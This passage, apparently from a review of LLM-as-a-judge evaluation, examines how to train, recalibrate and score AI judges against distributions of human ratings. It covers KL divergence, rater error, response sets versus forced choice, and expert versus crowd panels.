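Training on distributions had the opposite effect. Compared with majority-label training, it cut KL by 57% to 69% on SNLI and MNLI and by 12% to 30% on the other two datasets, while accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +2.2 points. Qwen2.5's KL on SNLI fell from 0.72 to 0.31, which means that the probability it gave to people's actual ratings, as a geometric average, rose from 49% to 73% of what the human frequencies gave. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the version published at the NeurIPS conference, calls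 the accuracy "competitive", which fits these results better than the claim of better accuracy in the preprint's abstract.

The training loss for one item has two parts:

loss = α × KL(*p̂*‖*q*) + (1 − α) × (−ln *q*(majority label)).

The first part pulls *q* towards the human frequencies, and the second pulls it towards certainty about the majority label. Both are weighted sums of −ln *q*(*k*) plus a constant, so the loss is lowest when *q* is a mixture of the two targets, with weight α on the human frequencies. With α = 0.8 and a 3–2 vote, the best prediction for the majority label is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68, compared with a human frequency of 0.60. Chen and colleagues include the second part to keep training stable, although it makes the target slightly overconfident. Removing the second part raised KL by between 0 and 0.07.

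Five ratings give only a rough estimate of *p*, so the method also trains against errors in *p̂*. Before each update of the model, it looks for the distribution near *p̂* that gives the largest divergence from the current prediction:

1. Start from *p̂* and take a small step in the direction that increases KL(*p̂*‖*q*) fastest.
2. If the result is no longer a valid distribution, or is further from *p̂* than a set radius, move it back to the nearest point that satisfies both conditions.
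3. Repeat five times, then train the model on the result instead of *p̂*.

Suppose three of five raters say "acceptable" and the judge gives that option a probability of 0.90. With a radius of 0.25, the largest the researchers tried, the target moves from 60/40 to about 42/58. The perturbation exaggerates the gap between the prediction and the ratings. The aim is a judge that does reasonably well for any *p* that could plausibly have produced the ratings.

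How much this step helped depended on the dataset. For Qwen2.5 on MNLI, switching from majority labels to distributions cut KL from 0.74 to 0.25, and the perturbation cut it by only another 0.02. On SummEval, KL fell from 0.74 to 0.64 with distributions and then to 0.52 with the perturbation. On MT-Bench, distributions alone left KL at 0.83, and the perturbation cut it to 0.68. When a pair has only one rating, its distribution is the same as its majority label, so switching to distributions adds no information. The perturbation may have lowered KL on MT-Bench simply by making the judge less confident. We can't tell from KL and accuracy, the two scores the researchers report, whether the judge got better at predicting which pairs people disagree on.

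The remaining KL is also hard to interpret because, with three options and five raters, a perfect judge could still have a KL of about 0.2 on divided items, and less where nearly everyone agrees. Qwen2.5's KL of 0.23 on MNLI may therefore leave little room for improvement.

### The same comparison with 100 raters

Kohli made a similar comparison on ChaosNLI in 2026. His DeBERTa models are classifiers, not judges, but he reports more scores than Chen and colleagues, and those scores conflict more clearly. The table gives the scores for three of his training targets, including the label smoothing described earlier.

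| Training target | Accuracy | ECE, majority label | Calibration error, ratings | KL | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 76.9% | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.226 | 0.49 |
| Smoothed majority label | 77.4% | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.177 | 0.46 |
| Frequencies among 100 raters | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.64 |

A developer comparing the models by accuracy would see no real difference, since the 0.9-point gain is within the variation between training runs. Choosing by ECE against the majority label would favor the first model, which has the worst KL of the three. This ECE is nearly the same for the second and third models, although only the third learned much about which items are contested.

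In Kohli's split of the squared error, using human frequencies instead of majority labels lowered the calibration part from 0.033 to 0.005 and raised resolution from 0.160 to 0.171, so about 70% of the improvement was in calibration. Smoothing alone, which needs no extra ratings, lowered the calibration part to 0.012 but left resolution at 0.161. Compared with smoothing, the extra ratings therefore helped most in telling items apart.

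The third model's training loss was the same KL divergence that Kohli used to score it, which may have given it an unfair advantage. But the test items were new, and its lead is clearest in entropy correlation, which no model was trained on. Fitting a temperature to each model's KL still left a gap, with the best smoothed model at 0.161 and the model trained on frequencies at 0.127. The gap in entropy correlation was even wider with RoBERTa-large, at 0.62 for training on frequencies and at most 0.37 for smoothing.

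Calibration error against the ratings was the least consistent of the distribution scores. Across nine combinations of data split and training run, the model trained on frequencies beat the best smoothed model every time on KL divergence and entropy correlation, but only six times on calibration error. Smoothing does well on calibration error for the same reason Judge B does.

Kohli leaves open whether his results carry over to large language models. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the improvement in KL carries over, but they didn't measure entropy correlation.

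### Refitting a judge on 20 to 320 ratings

Fine-tuning needs access to the model's weights and usually thousands of ratings. Maia Polo and colleagues instead leave the judge unchanged and learn how to translate its probabilities into human ones. Their method, Bridge, assumes that each response has a hidden score *Z* for how much people like it. People then give a rating of *k* or lower with probability

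Pr(rating ≤ *k*) = σ(αₖ − *Z*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The cutoffs αₖ separate adjacent ratings and are the same for every response. This is an ordered logit model. Suppose the ratings are "A wins", "tie" and "B wins", with cutoffs at −1 and 1. At *Z* = 0 the probabilities are 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27. At *Z* = 1 they are 0.12, 0.38 and 0.50.

The judge follows the same kind of formula, with its own cutoffs and its own score:

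*Z*(judge) = β*Z* + γ*X*.

Here β stretches or compresses the human score, and *X* holds features of the response, such as its length, that may affect the judge and people differently. Because *Z* is not observed, the method first estimates *Z*(judge) by finding the cutoffs and scores that best reproduce the judge's probabilities. It then fits αₖ, β and, optionally, γ to the human ratings by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy.

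For a yes/no question without features, this amounts to fitting a straight line to the judge's log odds. Applied to Judge D with unlimited ratings, it would give

human log odds = 0.556 + 0.747 × judge's log odds.

This is the combination of rescaling and shift that turns Judge D into Judge C.

The model is more restrictive on longer scales. Each item has only one number, *Z*, so two items with the same *Z* must get the same predicted spread. The refitted judge can't distinguish a response that everyone rates 3 from one that half the raters give 1 and half give 5. The formula reproduced judges' own probabilities with an average error below 0.04, so their distributions seldom break this pattern. Datasets with one rating per item can't show whether human ratings follow it.

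The test used six judges: GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-nano from 2025, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B from 2024, and two models specialised in judging, Selene-1-Mini and Prometheus-v2. The first dataset, BigGen Bench, has 2,780 responses rated from 1 to 5. The second has 5,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. The researchers refitted each judge on samples of 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 human labels, drawing ten samples of each size. They scored the results on separate items.

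Averaged over the six judges, the refit improved cross-entropy, calibration error and accuracy on both datasets without using any features *X*. Accuracy can improve because new cutoffs change some verdicts. The method also matched or beat a standard logistic regression on the judge's probabilities, with the clearest lead on BigGen Bench. On a five-point scale, Bridge has to learn four cutoffs and β, while the regression has to learn 24 numbers, which is difficult with only 20 labels. Giving GPT-4o-mini up to 80 rated examples in its prompt helped only slightly.

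These results rest on individual human labels, so they can't show how close any judge came to *p*. They are also averaged over six judges, so some judges may not have improved. The gain in calibration is probably a little larger than it looks, because the BigGen Bench test set has about 55 responses per bin. With that few, a perfectly calibrated judge would show an error of about 0.04 by chance for a rating that people give 20% of the time.

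Adding features of the response lowered cross-entropy further, although most of the gain came from the refit alone. Unlike the plain refit, adding features can reduce the grouping part of the KL divergence.

The fitted features also show that, on both datasets, all six judges scored long responses lower than people did, after allowing for the hidden score. Earlier researchers had warned that AI judges favour long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the conflict to method, because the earlier studies compared whole systems and theirs compares individual responses. The data are observational, so people may value something that tends to accompany length rather than length itself.

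### Temperature scaling compared with training on votes

Li and colleagues trained judges to state the probability that people prefer the second of two responses. In one version, the model learned to write out the share of ten votes for each of 5,000 pairs. In the other, it learned by trial and error from 50,000 pairs with one vote each. After each answer *q* it received the reward

1 − (*q* − *y*)²,

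where *y* is 1 if the vote went to the second response and 0 otherwise. This is one minus the Brier score, so the average reward is highest when the judge states the true share. A third version used a logarithmic reward. The table compares them with temperature scaling on 1,000 test pairs with ten votes each, for two models from 2024.

| Model and method | Squared error | Agreement with majority | ECE |
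|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, token probabilities | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.129 |
| Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained on ten-vote shares | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 |
| Gemma-2-9B, squared-error reward | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2-9B, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 85.5% | 0.114 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, temperature scaling | 0.117 | 74.0% | 0.153 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, squared-error reward | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.102 |

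For Gemma, temperature scaling has the best calibration error, but the squared-error reward comes closer to the vote shares and agrees more often with the majority. So Li and colleagues' claim that their methods beat the alternatives on all measures isn't quite right, though a difference of 0.005 in calibration error on 1,000 pairs could easily be chance. For Qwen, the trained model is better on every score.

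Temperature scaling left Gemma's agreement at 80.7% because it can't change a verdict. Training can change verdicts, and it also made them more stable. Qwen gave the same verdict with the responses in either order 65% of the time before training and 90% of the time after it.

Both rewards are proper scores, so with unlimited data and a perfect learner they would lead to the same judge. In practice, the logarithmic reward did worse for both models. Li and colleagues suspect that its heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable. The test also slightly favours the other reward because it measures squared error, which that reward trains the judge to reduce.

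They also conclude that collecting one vote on each of many pairs uses a labelling budget better than collecting ten votes on each of fewer pairs. This agrees with the earlier arguments for spreading ratings over more items, but the training method changed along with the data, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The main weakness is that the votes came from an AI model (Gemini-2.5-Flash) playing personas, not from people. Sampling noise from using only ten votes matters less, because it adds at most 0.025 to the squared error.

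A separate test used 1,000 pairs from the PandaLM dataset, each rated by three human experts. Gemma with the squared-error reward agreed with the majority of experts 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. But this test scored only verdicts, so no result in the paper shows whether the judge's probabilities match how human raters split.

### Does the judge's spread show where people disagree?

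An untrained judge's distribution over scores holds more information than its most probable score alone. Wang and colleagues had models from 2023 and 2024 score two responses separately on a scale of 1 to 9. Comparing the most probable score for each response often produced a tie. For example, if one response has probabilities of 0.6 for a 7 and 0.4 for an 8, and the other has 0.6 for a 7 and 0.4 for a 6, both get a 7. But their averages are 7.4 and 6.6, which shows a preference for the first.

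Across judges, prompts and datasets, the average score was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. On a benchmark of 2,985 pairs, using the average raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o without reasoning, and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ties explain nearly all of this improvement. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs, which count as half right, and the average chose correctly on 72% of them. Raising accuracy on those pairs from 50% to 72% adds 0.17 × 0.22, or nearly four points, to the total.

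The evidence that the spread of a judge's distribution matches human disagreement is much weaker. Wang and colleagues correlated the standard deviation of the judge's distribution with that of the human ratings. On 961 MT-Bench pairs with more than one rating, the rank correlation was 0.19 to 0.27 for GPT-4o and −0.04 to 0.24 for Llama-3.1-8B. On 1,000 single responses, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.36 for correctness, 0.24 for helpfulness, and about zero for complexity and verbosity.

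Small panels lower these correlations. The ceiling of 0.44 for three raters in Kohli's data doesn't apply directly to MT-Bench, but a correlation of 0.25 there may be a good part of what was attainable. The values near zero are harder to explain this way, since the raters differed about as much on those qualities as on the others.

Newer models did no better on emotions. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* had four models label 2,000 Reddit comments with one of 28 categories, 40 times per comment. Three to five people had labelled each comment. The rank correlation between the entropy of the model's labels and the entropy of the human labels was 0.23 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.24 for Qwen3-8B. RoBERTa, trained on the same collection of comments, reached 0.47 against the same human labels, so the small number of raters per comment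 can't explain the whole shortfall. Some of the 2,000 comments may have been in RoBERTa's training data, which would have inflated its score.

Much of the models' error had little to do with disagreement among raters. Even on comments where all the raters chose the same emotion, the models' Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. The models matched the raters well on emotions signalled by particular words, such as gratitude, and badly on ones that depend on context, such as realisation.

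Recalibration cut the divergence by 12% to 14% for GPT, Claude and Llama but raised Qwen3-8B's from 0.453 to 0.471. The recalibration adjusted each emotion separately and could change the probabilities but not reverse their order. Qwen3-8B had started with the lowest divergence and the least lopsided errors, so the adjustment had less to correct.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked a model how people would disagree, which none of the tests above did. In August 2026 he had gpt-5.6-terra predict the distribution of the 100 ratings for each of 3,113 ChaosNLI items. As a benchmark, he split each item's raters into two groups of 50, whose frequencies differed by an average total variation distance of 0.08. The model's predictions missed by roughly 0.24, about three times as much, while a perfect judge would miss by about 0.06.

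So a 2026 model with no training on these ratings is about as far from the human split as Baan and colleagues' RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained on the task. RoBERTa's distance from the human split was 0.22 to 0.26 on the SNLI part of the data.

Lail's model still values each prediction at about five extra human ratings on almost every item, an estimate based on ratings already collected. If the model's assumptions hold, this is the same quantity as the *J*/*E* used to value the panel of 32 judges, which was worth 2.3 and 3.75 ratings on the two premise-and-statement tasks. One model that predicts the split in human ratings may therefore be worth more than 32 models that each cast a single vote, though the two studies used different models and sets of items.

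The confidence that gpt-5.6-terra stated in its predictions did not indicate how accurate they were. On ChaosNLI, its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100. Lail also asked the model to predict rolls of 500 three-sided dice whose biases he knew. When his description of a die contained no information, the model's average confidence was 91. When he described the die only as weighted, confidence fell to 0.4, although the predictions were just as far off.

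A judge's uncertainty can come from disagreement among people or from how poorly the judge can predict their ratings, and entropy doesn't separate the two. The difference matters when an evaluator uses the judge to decide which items need more expert ratings. Lail simulated sending a tenth of the ChaosNLI items for another rating. Choosing the items with the highest entropy removed 8.2 units of error, while choosing those where his model estimated the most uncertainty of the second kind removed 15.0. Choosing the items with the fewest ratings removed 14.3, so he has not yet shown that his more complex estimate is worth using on real disagreement.

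### Keeping weak judges in a calibrated panel

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues that developers with several judges are wrong to keep only the most accurate ones, as they usually do, if the goal is good probabilities and some labelled items are available for calibration. The theoretical argument is sound. If the evaluator knows how each judge's votes relate to the answer, an extra judge can't make the best possible prediction worse, because the evaluator can ignore its votes. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, since the evaluator can reverse its verdicts. When judges err independently, the ideal weight for a judge with accuracy *a* is ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which is −0.85 for the 30% judge and 0.85 for the 70% judge.

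With real data the evaluator has to estimate these weights, so Li tested the idea on four benchmarks where each pair of responses has one correct answer. On JudgeBench, with 38 judges and 350 pairs, dropping weak judges helped before calibration. The three most accurate judges together were right 80.3% of the time with a cross-entropy of 0.50, compared with 73.9% and 1.22 for the full panel. After calibration on half the pairs, the full panel had the lower cross-entropy, at 0.016 compared with 0.019 for the top three. On another benchmark, with 174 judges, the full panel had a cross-entropy of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the top five.

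The calibrated figures are too good to accept as they stand. A wrong verdict on a two-option item has a log loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so an average cross-entropy of 0.016 requires an accuracy of at least 97.7%. The full panel was right 73.9% of the time before calibration. Calibration only adjusts the panel's combined probability, so it could raise accuracy that much only if the probabilities already separated the two answers almost perfectly, but around the wrong threshold. The correct answer may nearly always have had the same code in the data, in which case the calibrator could predict it without any judges. The reversal might survive a corrected analysis, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

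Even a sound result on these benchmarks would only cover items with right answers, whereas a panel that predicts rating distributions has to reproduce how human raters split. The closest evidence comes from the study of 32 judges on ChaosNLI, where small panels improved when one or two accurate judges were replaced with less accurate ones that made different errors. Those panels counted every vote equally. Fitting a weight for each judge on one set of human ratings and measuring cross-entropy on another would test Li's claim for contested items.

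## Which human distribution the judge is scored against

All the scores so far use the human ratings as the target. Adding raters reduces the sampling error in that target, but it doesn't help if the ratings are inaccurate about what people think or come from the wrong people, and an accurate judge can then score badly.

### Rater error

Suppose raters click the wrong button one time in ten, whatever they think of the response. If 90% of the population finds a response acceptable, the share of "acceptable" ratings will be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. On a contested item that 60% find acceptable, the share will be 58%. Judge C still predicts 90% and 60%, so it looks overconfident, with a KL divergence of 0.03 on the easy items. The table shows the scores with and without these errors. It also includes a judge that predicts 82% and 58%. Calibration error is measured against the ratings.

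| | KL, no errors | KL, one in ten wrong | Calibration error, no errors | Calibration error, one in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.660 | 0.813 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Judge B | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Judge C | 0 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Judge D | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Added judge (82%, 58%) | 0.013 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The added judge overstates disagreement, but it gets perfect scores once the ratings contain errors. Random errors pull every split towards 50/50, which favours judges that predict too much disagreement. More raters wouldn't fix this, because a thousand people with the same error rate would still split 82/18. Accuracy against the population's majority label stays the same, since the errors don't move any share across 50%.

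An evaluator who knows the error rate *e* can apply the same errors to the judge's predictions before scoring them:

*q*′ = (1 − 2*e*)*q* + *e*.

Adjusting Judge C's predictions changes 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.82 and 0.58, and the judge's KL divergence returns to zero. This is safer than adjusting the ratings, which would give an item an acceptance rate of −12.5% if none of its few raters chose "acceptable".

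### Telling errors from disagreement

The error rate *e* can't be estimated from one rating per person, because an 82/18 split of ratings could also come from an 82/18 split of opinion with no errors. Asking the same people again provides more information. If opinions are stable and errors are independent, a person's two ratings will differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), which is 18% when *e* is 0.1.

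People fairly often change their ratings when they rate the same thing twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in the reverse order. Of 24 repeated ratings, 16 were identical to the first for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. With so few repeats, the true rate of identical ratings for overall similarity could be from about 47% to 82%.

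*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) repeated some of its image ratings after five months. The rank correlation was 0.79 between a person's first and second ratings and 0.67 between different people's ratings. If we treat these correlations as rough shares of variance, about two-thirds of the variation between people (0.21 out of 0.33) would remain even if everyone held the same view.

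But inconsistency isn't always error. Suppose every rater is unsure about a response and would call it acceptable 60% of the time. A person's two ratings would then differ 48% of the time. The formula above would give an error rate of 40% and imply that the whole population really finds the response acceptable. Repeated ratings also don't reveal mistakes that people make consistently. In an example from *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, a rater without medical knowledge twice marks a true claim about vitamin D as false.

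Asking people to explain their labels helps with both problems. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label 500 ChaosNLI items and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same people judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. They accepted 88.6% of their own explanations. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

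Removing these errors cut the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Roughly a third of the labels beyond the first were therefore errors, and the rest reflected disagreement that remained after a second look. This test isn't perfect either. In one item, the premise was that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One person called this a contradiction and later rejected their own explanation, but two of the other three accepted it. That person may have changed their mind after reading the others' reasons.

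*From Ground Truth to Measurement* analyses the same data using two definitions of error, departing from the consensus and rejecting one's own explanation. On ambiguous items, the odds of the first kind of error were nine times higher, while the odds of the second were about a third lower. So people who disagreed with the consensus on those items mostly stood by their answers. The researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels, which probably exaggerates the first figure. Even so, an evaluator who removed every minority label as an error would remove a lot of real disagreement.

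### When several answers seem reasonable

A careful rater can also give a misleading rating if the form allows only one answer. Suppose 30% of people think "yes" is the only reasonable answer to "Is this response toxic?", 30% think "no" is, and 40% think both are reasonable. If everyone in the last group picks "yes", 70% of the ratings are "yes". If they all pick "no" instead, only 30% are, so the majority label changes even though nobody's opinion has.

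Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study how this affects the choice of a judge. They call a question that requires a single answer "forced choice", and the set of all the answers a rater finds reasonable a "response set". An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out their model of how an opinion becomes a rating:

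1. Each rater has a stable response set, which contains the answers they would consistently endorse if they were careful. The list θ gives the share of the population with each possible set.
2. Mistakes can add answers to the set or remove them. A table of probabilities, *E*, describes how often each stable set turns into each observed one.
3. If the form allows only one answer, the rater picks one from the observed set. A second table, *F*, gives the probability of each pick.

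The distribution of forced-choice ratings is then *O* = *F E* θ. In the example, θ = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). If there are no mistakes and a share *s* of the undecided group picks "yes", the formula gives

share of "yes" ratings = 0.3 + 0.4*s*.

An evaluator sees only the total, so a 50/50 split could mean either that *s* is one half or that nobody is undecided and people are evenly divided. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice ratings determine θ only when every possible response set has its own option on the form. Adding a "maybe" option, with an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable, would meet this condition. The model also makes the strong assumption that *E* and *F* are the same for all raters of an item, although one person may say "toxic" whenever they are in doubt while another never does.

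Raters can also mark every answer they find reasonable. In the example, 70% would mark "yes" and 70% would mark "no". These shares add up to more than 100%, so they don't form a distribution over the two answers. Guerdan and colleagues compare them with the judge's shares using squared error.

Forced-choice ratings and response sets can give opposite results. Suppose a judge has the same response sets as people, but picks "no" when both answers are reasonable, while people pick "yes". If the forced-choice ratings are 70/30 for people and 30/70 for the judge, the judge has the wrong majority label and a KL divergence of 0.34, even though its squared error on response sets is zero. Suppose a second judge rates only "yes" as reasonable in 70% of its runs and only "no" in the other 30%. It matches the forced-choice ratings exactly, but its response sets contain "no" only 30% of the time, compared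 with 70% for people.

### What choosing a judge by forced choice costs

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by the usual agreement scores on forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets. In an example from the paper's code repository, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but ranked fourth on forced-choice agreement.

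The judge was scored on two uses, content filtering and prevalence estimation. In content filtering, an item counts as toxic if at least a chosen share of raters, τ, include "toxic" in their response sets, and the score is how often the judge's response sets lead to the same decision as people's. In prevalence estimation, the score is the difference between the share of items that count as toxic based on the judge's response sets and the share based on people's.

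The earlier version of the paper, which used eight models, gives more detail. The researchers ran each judge ten times per item with each form. The human datasets contained only forced-choice ratings, so the researchers had to simulate the human response sets. They did this with a parameter β, the probability that someone who picked the negative answer also found the positive one reasonable. In the example above, if the undecided group splits evenly, 50% of people pick "no" and 20% of all people pick "no" while also accepting "yes", so β is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. For a yes/no question, this gives

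share accepting "yes" = *O*(yes) + β × *O*(no) = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7.

β varied widely between judges, from about 0.1 to 0.53 when they rated the fluency of summaries. The researchers didn't know the human β, so they tried values across the range they had found for the judges.

KL divergence with the human distribution first did best among the forced-choice scores. It was nearly as good as squared error on response sets until the human β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Selecting by scores based only on verdicts, such as accuracy and kappa, led to worse judges even at low β. On the fluency task, for example, selecting by KL divergence with the judge's distribution first led to GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 0.28. Both models are now old, but newer judges could differ in the same way when they have to pick one answer.

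The simulation used the same β for every item in a task, so it can't show the full effect of collecting response sets. For a yes/no question with β = 0.3 and τ = 0.5, the rule "at least half of people accept 'yes'" is equivalent to "at least 29% of people pick 'yes'". An evaluator who knew β could therefore make the same decisions from forced-choice ratings by lowering the threshold. In reality β probably varies between items, since few people who call a friendly greeting harmless would also accept "toxic". Real response sets would capture that variation, so the simulation may understate their value, though it may overstate it if people's β is lower than the values tested.

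For existing forced-choice datasets, the researchers suggest collecting both kinds of rating on a small sample. In their simulation, 100 paired ratings were enough to estimate *F* and choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. If that isn't possible, they recommend KL divergence with the human distribution as the first choice in the earlier version of the paper, but Jensen–Shannon divergence in the code repository. Both metrics use the whole forced-choice distribution, but neither can recover information that the rating form didn't collect.

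Response sets have problems too. According to the code repository, they may be easier for raters on yes/no questions and slower when there are many options, but this needs more research. People also differ in how readily they mark a second answer. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes one rater who gave a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 texts and very rarely added another, so a single mark from that person doesn't show that they found the other emotions unreasonable.

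According to the code repository, rankings of judges also stay stable when response sets contain mistakes. The underlying proof shows this only under a certain condition, and the researchers acknowledge that rankings can reverse when the condition fails. Their experiments met the condition because they simulated judges by adding random errors unrelated to the raters' mistakes. The worked example shows how the condition can fail. Random clicks favour the judge that predicts 82% and 58% over Judge C, because the favoured judge is wrong in the same direction as the ratings.

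### Experts and crowdworkers

Even error-free ratings reflect only the views of the people who gave them. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries from SummEval. Narayanan's judge, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

Random error by the crowdworkers can't explain this gap, because each crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. A weak judge doesn't explain it either, because the experts' average ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge did, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07. As the judge's size increased from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053.

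The two panels seem to have rated different things. The dataset contains 16 systems' summaries of 100 articles. Differences between systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. Differences between articles explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings. A developer who wants to know which system writes better summaries would therefore learn almost nothing from the crowd's ratings, or from a judge that matched them perfectly.

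Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second. Krippendorff's alpha among the experts rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. The procedure therefore changed both the experts' scores and how much they disagreed, and a judge that matched their first-round spread would have looked too uncertain against the second. The result comes from one dataset and one family of models, and it concerns correlations with average ratings. Still, a single *q* can't equal two different distributions, so its KL divergence can't be zero against both.

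Panels can also differ within one project. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), teams labeled political arguments with unstated parts. Alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 between batches under the same guidelines, and the paper attributes most of this to who was on each team. A judge's KL divergence could vary between such batches even if the judge performed equally well on all.

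The evaluator should decide whose ratings matter before collecting any, and report scores separately for panels whose ratings may differ. Pooling the SummEval ratings, for example, would give the crowdworkers five-eighths of the weight only because there were five of them and three experts.

### Should a judge reproduce disagreement at all?

Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) named this kind of disagreement "human label variation" and argued that it is information rather than noise. Weber-Genzel and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, which collected 50 ratings for each of nearly 500 premise-and-statement items and found that the disagreement couldn't be dismissed as noise. ChaosNLI found the same with 100 ratings per item, and many disagreements in *VariErr NLI* remained after a second review. If careful people still disagree about an item,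 a judge that reports only the majority view hides that disagreement.

The case for a single standard is strongest when the item has a right answer, because the spread of ratings then comes mostly from errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* considers a single shared truth reasonable for tasks such as recognising objects or digits.

Written rules can provide a single standard too. If a company's rule forbids publishing anyone's home address, a rater who approves a response containing one has misapplied the rule, and the judge shouldn't reproduce that mistake. The developer can still use all three scores by replacing the rating distribution with a trained reviewer's decision as the reference. The judge's probability is then its estimate of how likely the response is to break the rule.

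Many rules are vague, so two careful people can disagree about whether a joke is "demeaning". Choosing one of them as the expert doesn't make the rule any clearer, but the developer can use their disagreement to see where to rewrite it. Nakamura and colleagues found that clearer instructions can more than double the agreement between coders. A judge trained to match ratings made under the old instructions would have learned to reproduce confusion that the new ones removed.

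*From Ground Truth to Measurement* proposes a test for choosing between the two approaches. The evaluator has raters check one another's labels and estimates how much the results vary between items, between people and between pairs of people. If most of the variation is between items, some items are harder than others, and a single standard is plausible. If people or pairs differ consistently, the raters probably hold different standards.

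The test's results can be hard to interpret. In the *VariErr NLI* data, the frequency of error varied more between items than between people when error meant departing from the consensus, but almost all of the variation was between people when it meant rejecting one's own explanation. The conclusion can therefore depend on the definition of error, and four raters are too few to measure differences between people well. The test can inform the choice of target, but someone still has to judge whether the question has a right answer.

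### Letting the use decide

A third view is that the score should depend on how the ratings will be used. Guerdan and colleagues' two uses show why. Suppose a developer wants to know how common objectionable responses are in the worked example. The developer could measure the average share of people who reject a response, or the share of responses that more than 30% of people reject. The table also includes the earlier judge that swaps the two predictions, giving "acceptable" a probability of 0.60 on the easy items and 0.90 on the contested ones.

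| | Average share who reject | Share of items that over 30% reject | Same filtering decision as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater population | 25% | 50% | – |
| Judge A | 1% | 0% | 50% |
| Judge B | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Judge C | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Judge D | 32.5% | 50% | 100% |
| Judge with swapped predictions | 25% | 50% | 0% |

Judge B gives the right average and Judge D doesn't, although Judge D has the lower KL divergence. Judge D is more accurate than Judge B on the share of items above the threshold. The judge with swapped predictions gets both the average and the share right but makes the wrong filtering decision on every item. A developer who had checked only those two figures could use it as a filter and block the wrong half of the items.

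If the developer knows how the judge will be used, it makes sense to measure performance on that use directly. But developers often reuse a judge for purposes they hadn't planned, and a threshold may change after the evaluation. KL divergence and squared error suit these cases better, because a judge that gets *p* right on every item will give correct answers for all of these uses and thresholds.

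How the judge will be used also determines which form the raters should fill in. A company that wants to predict which of two chatbots its customers will choose should use forced choice, because the customers will also have to choose one. If it wants to block any response that a substantial minority could reasonably find offensive, it needs response sets, since a rater who picks "not offensive" in a forced choice may still think "offensive" is a reasonable answer.
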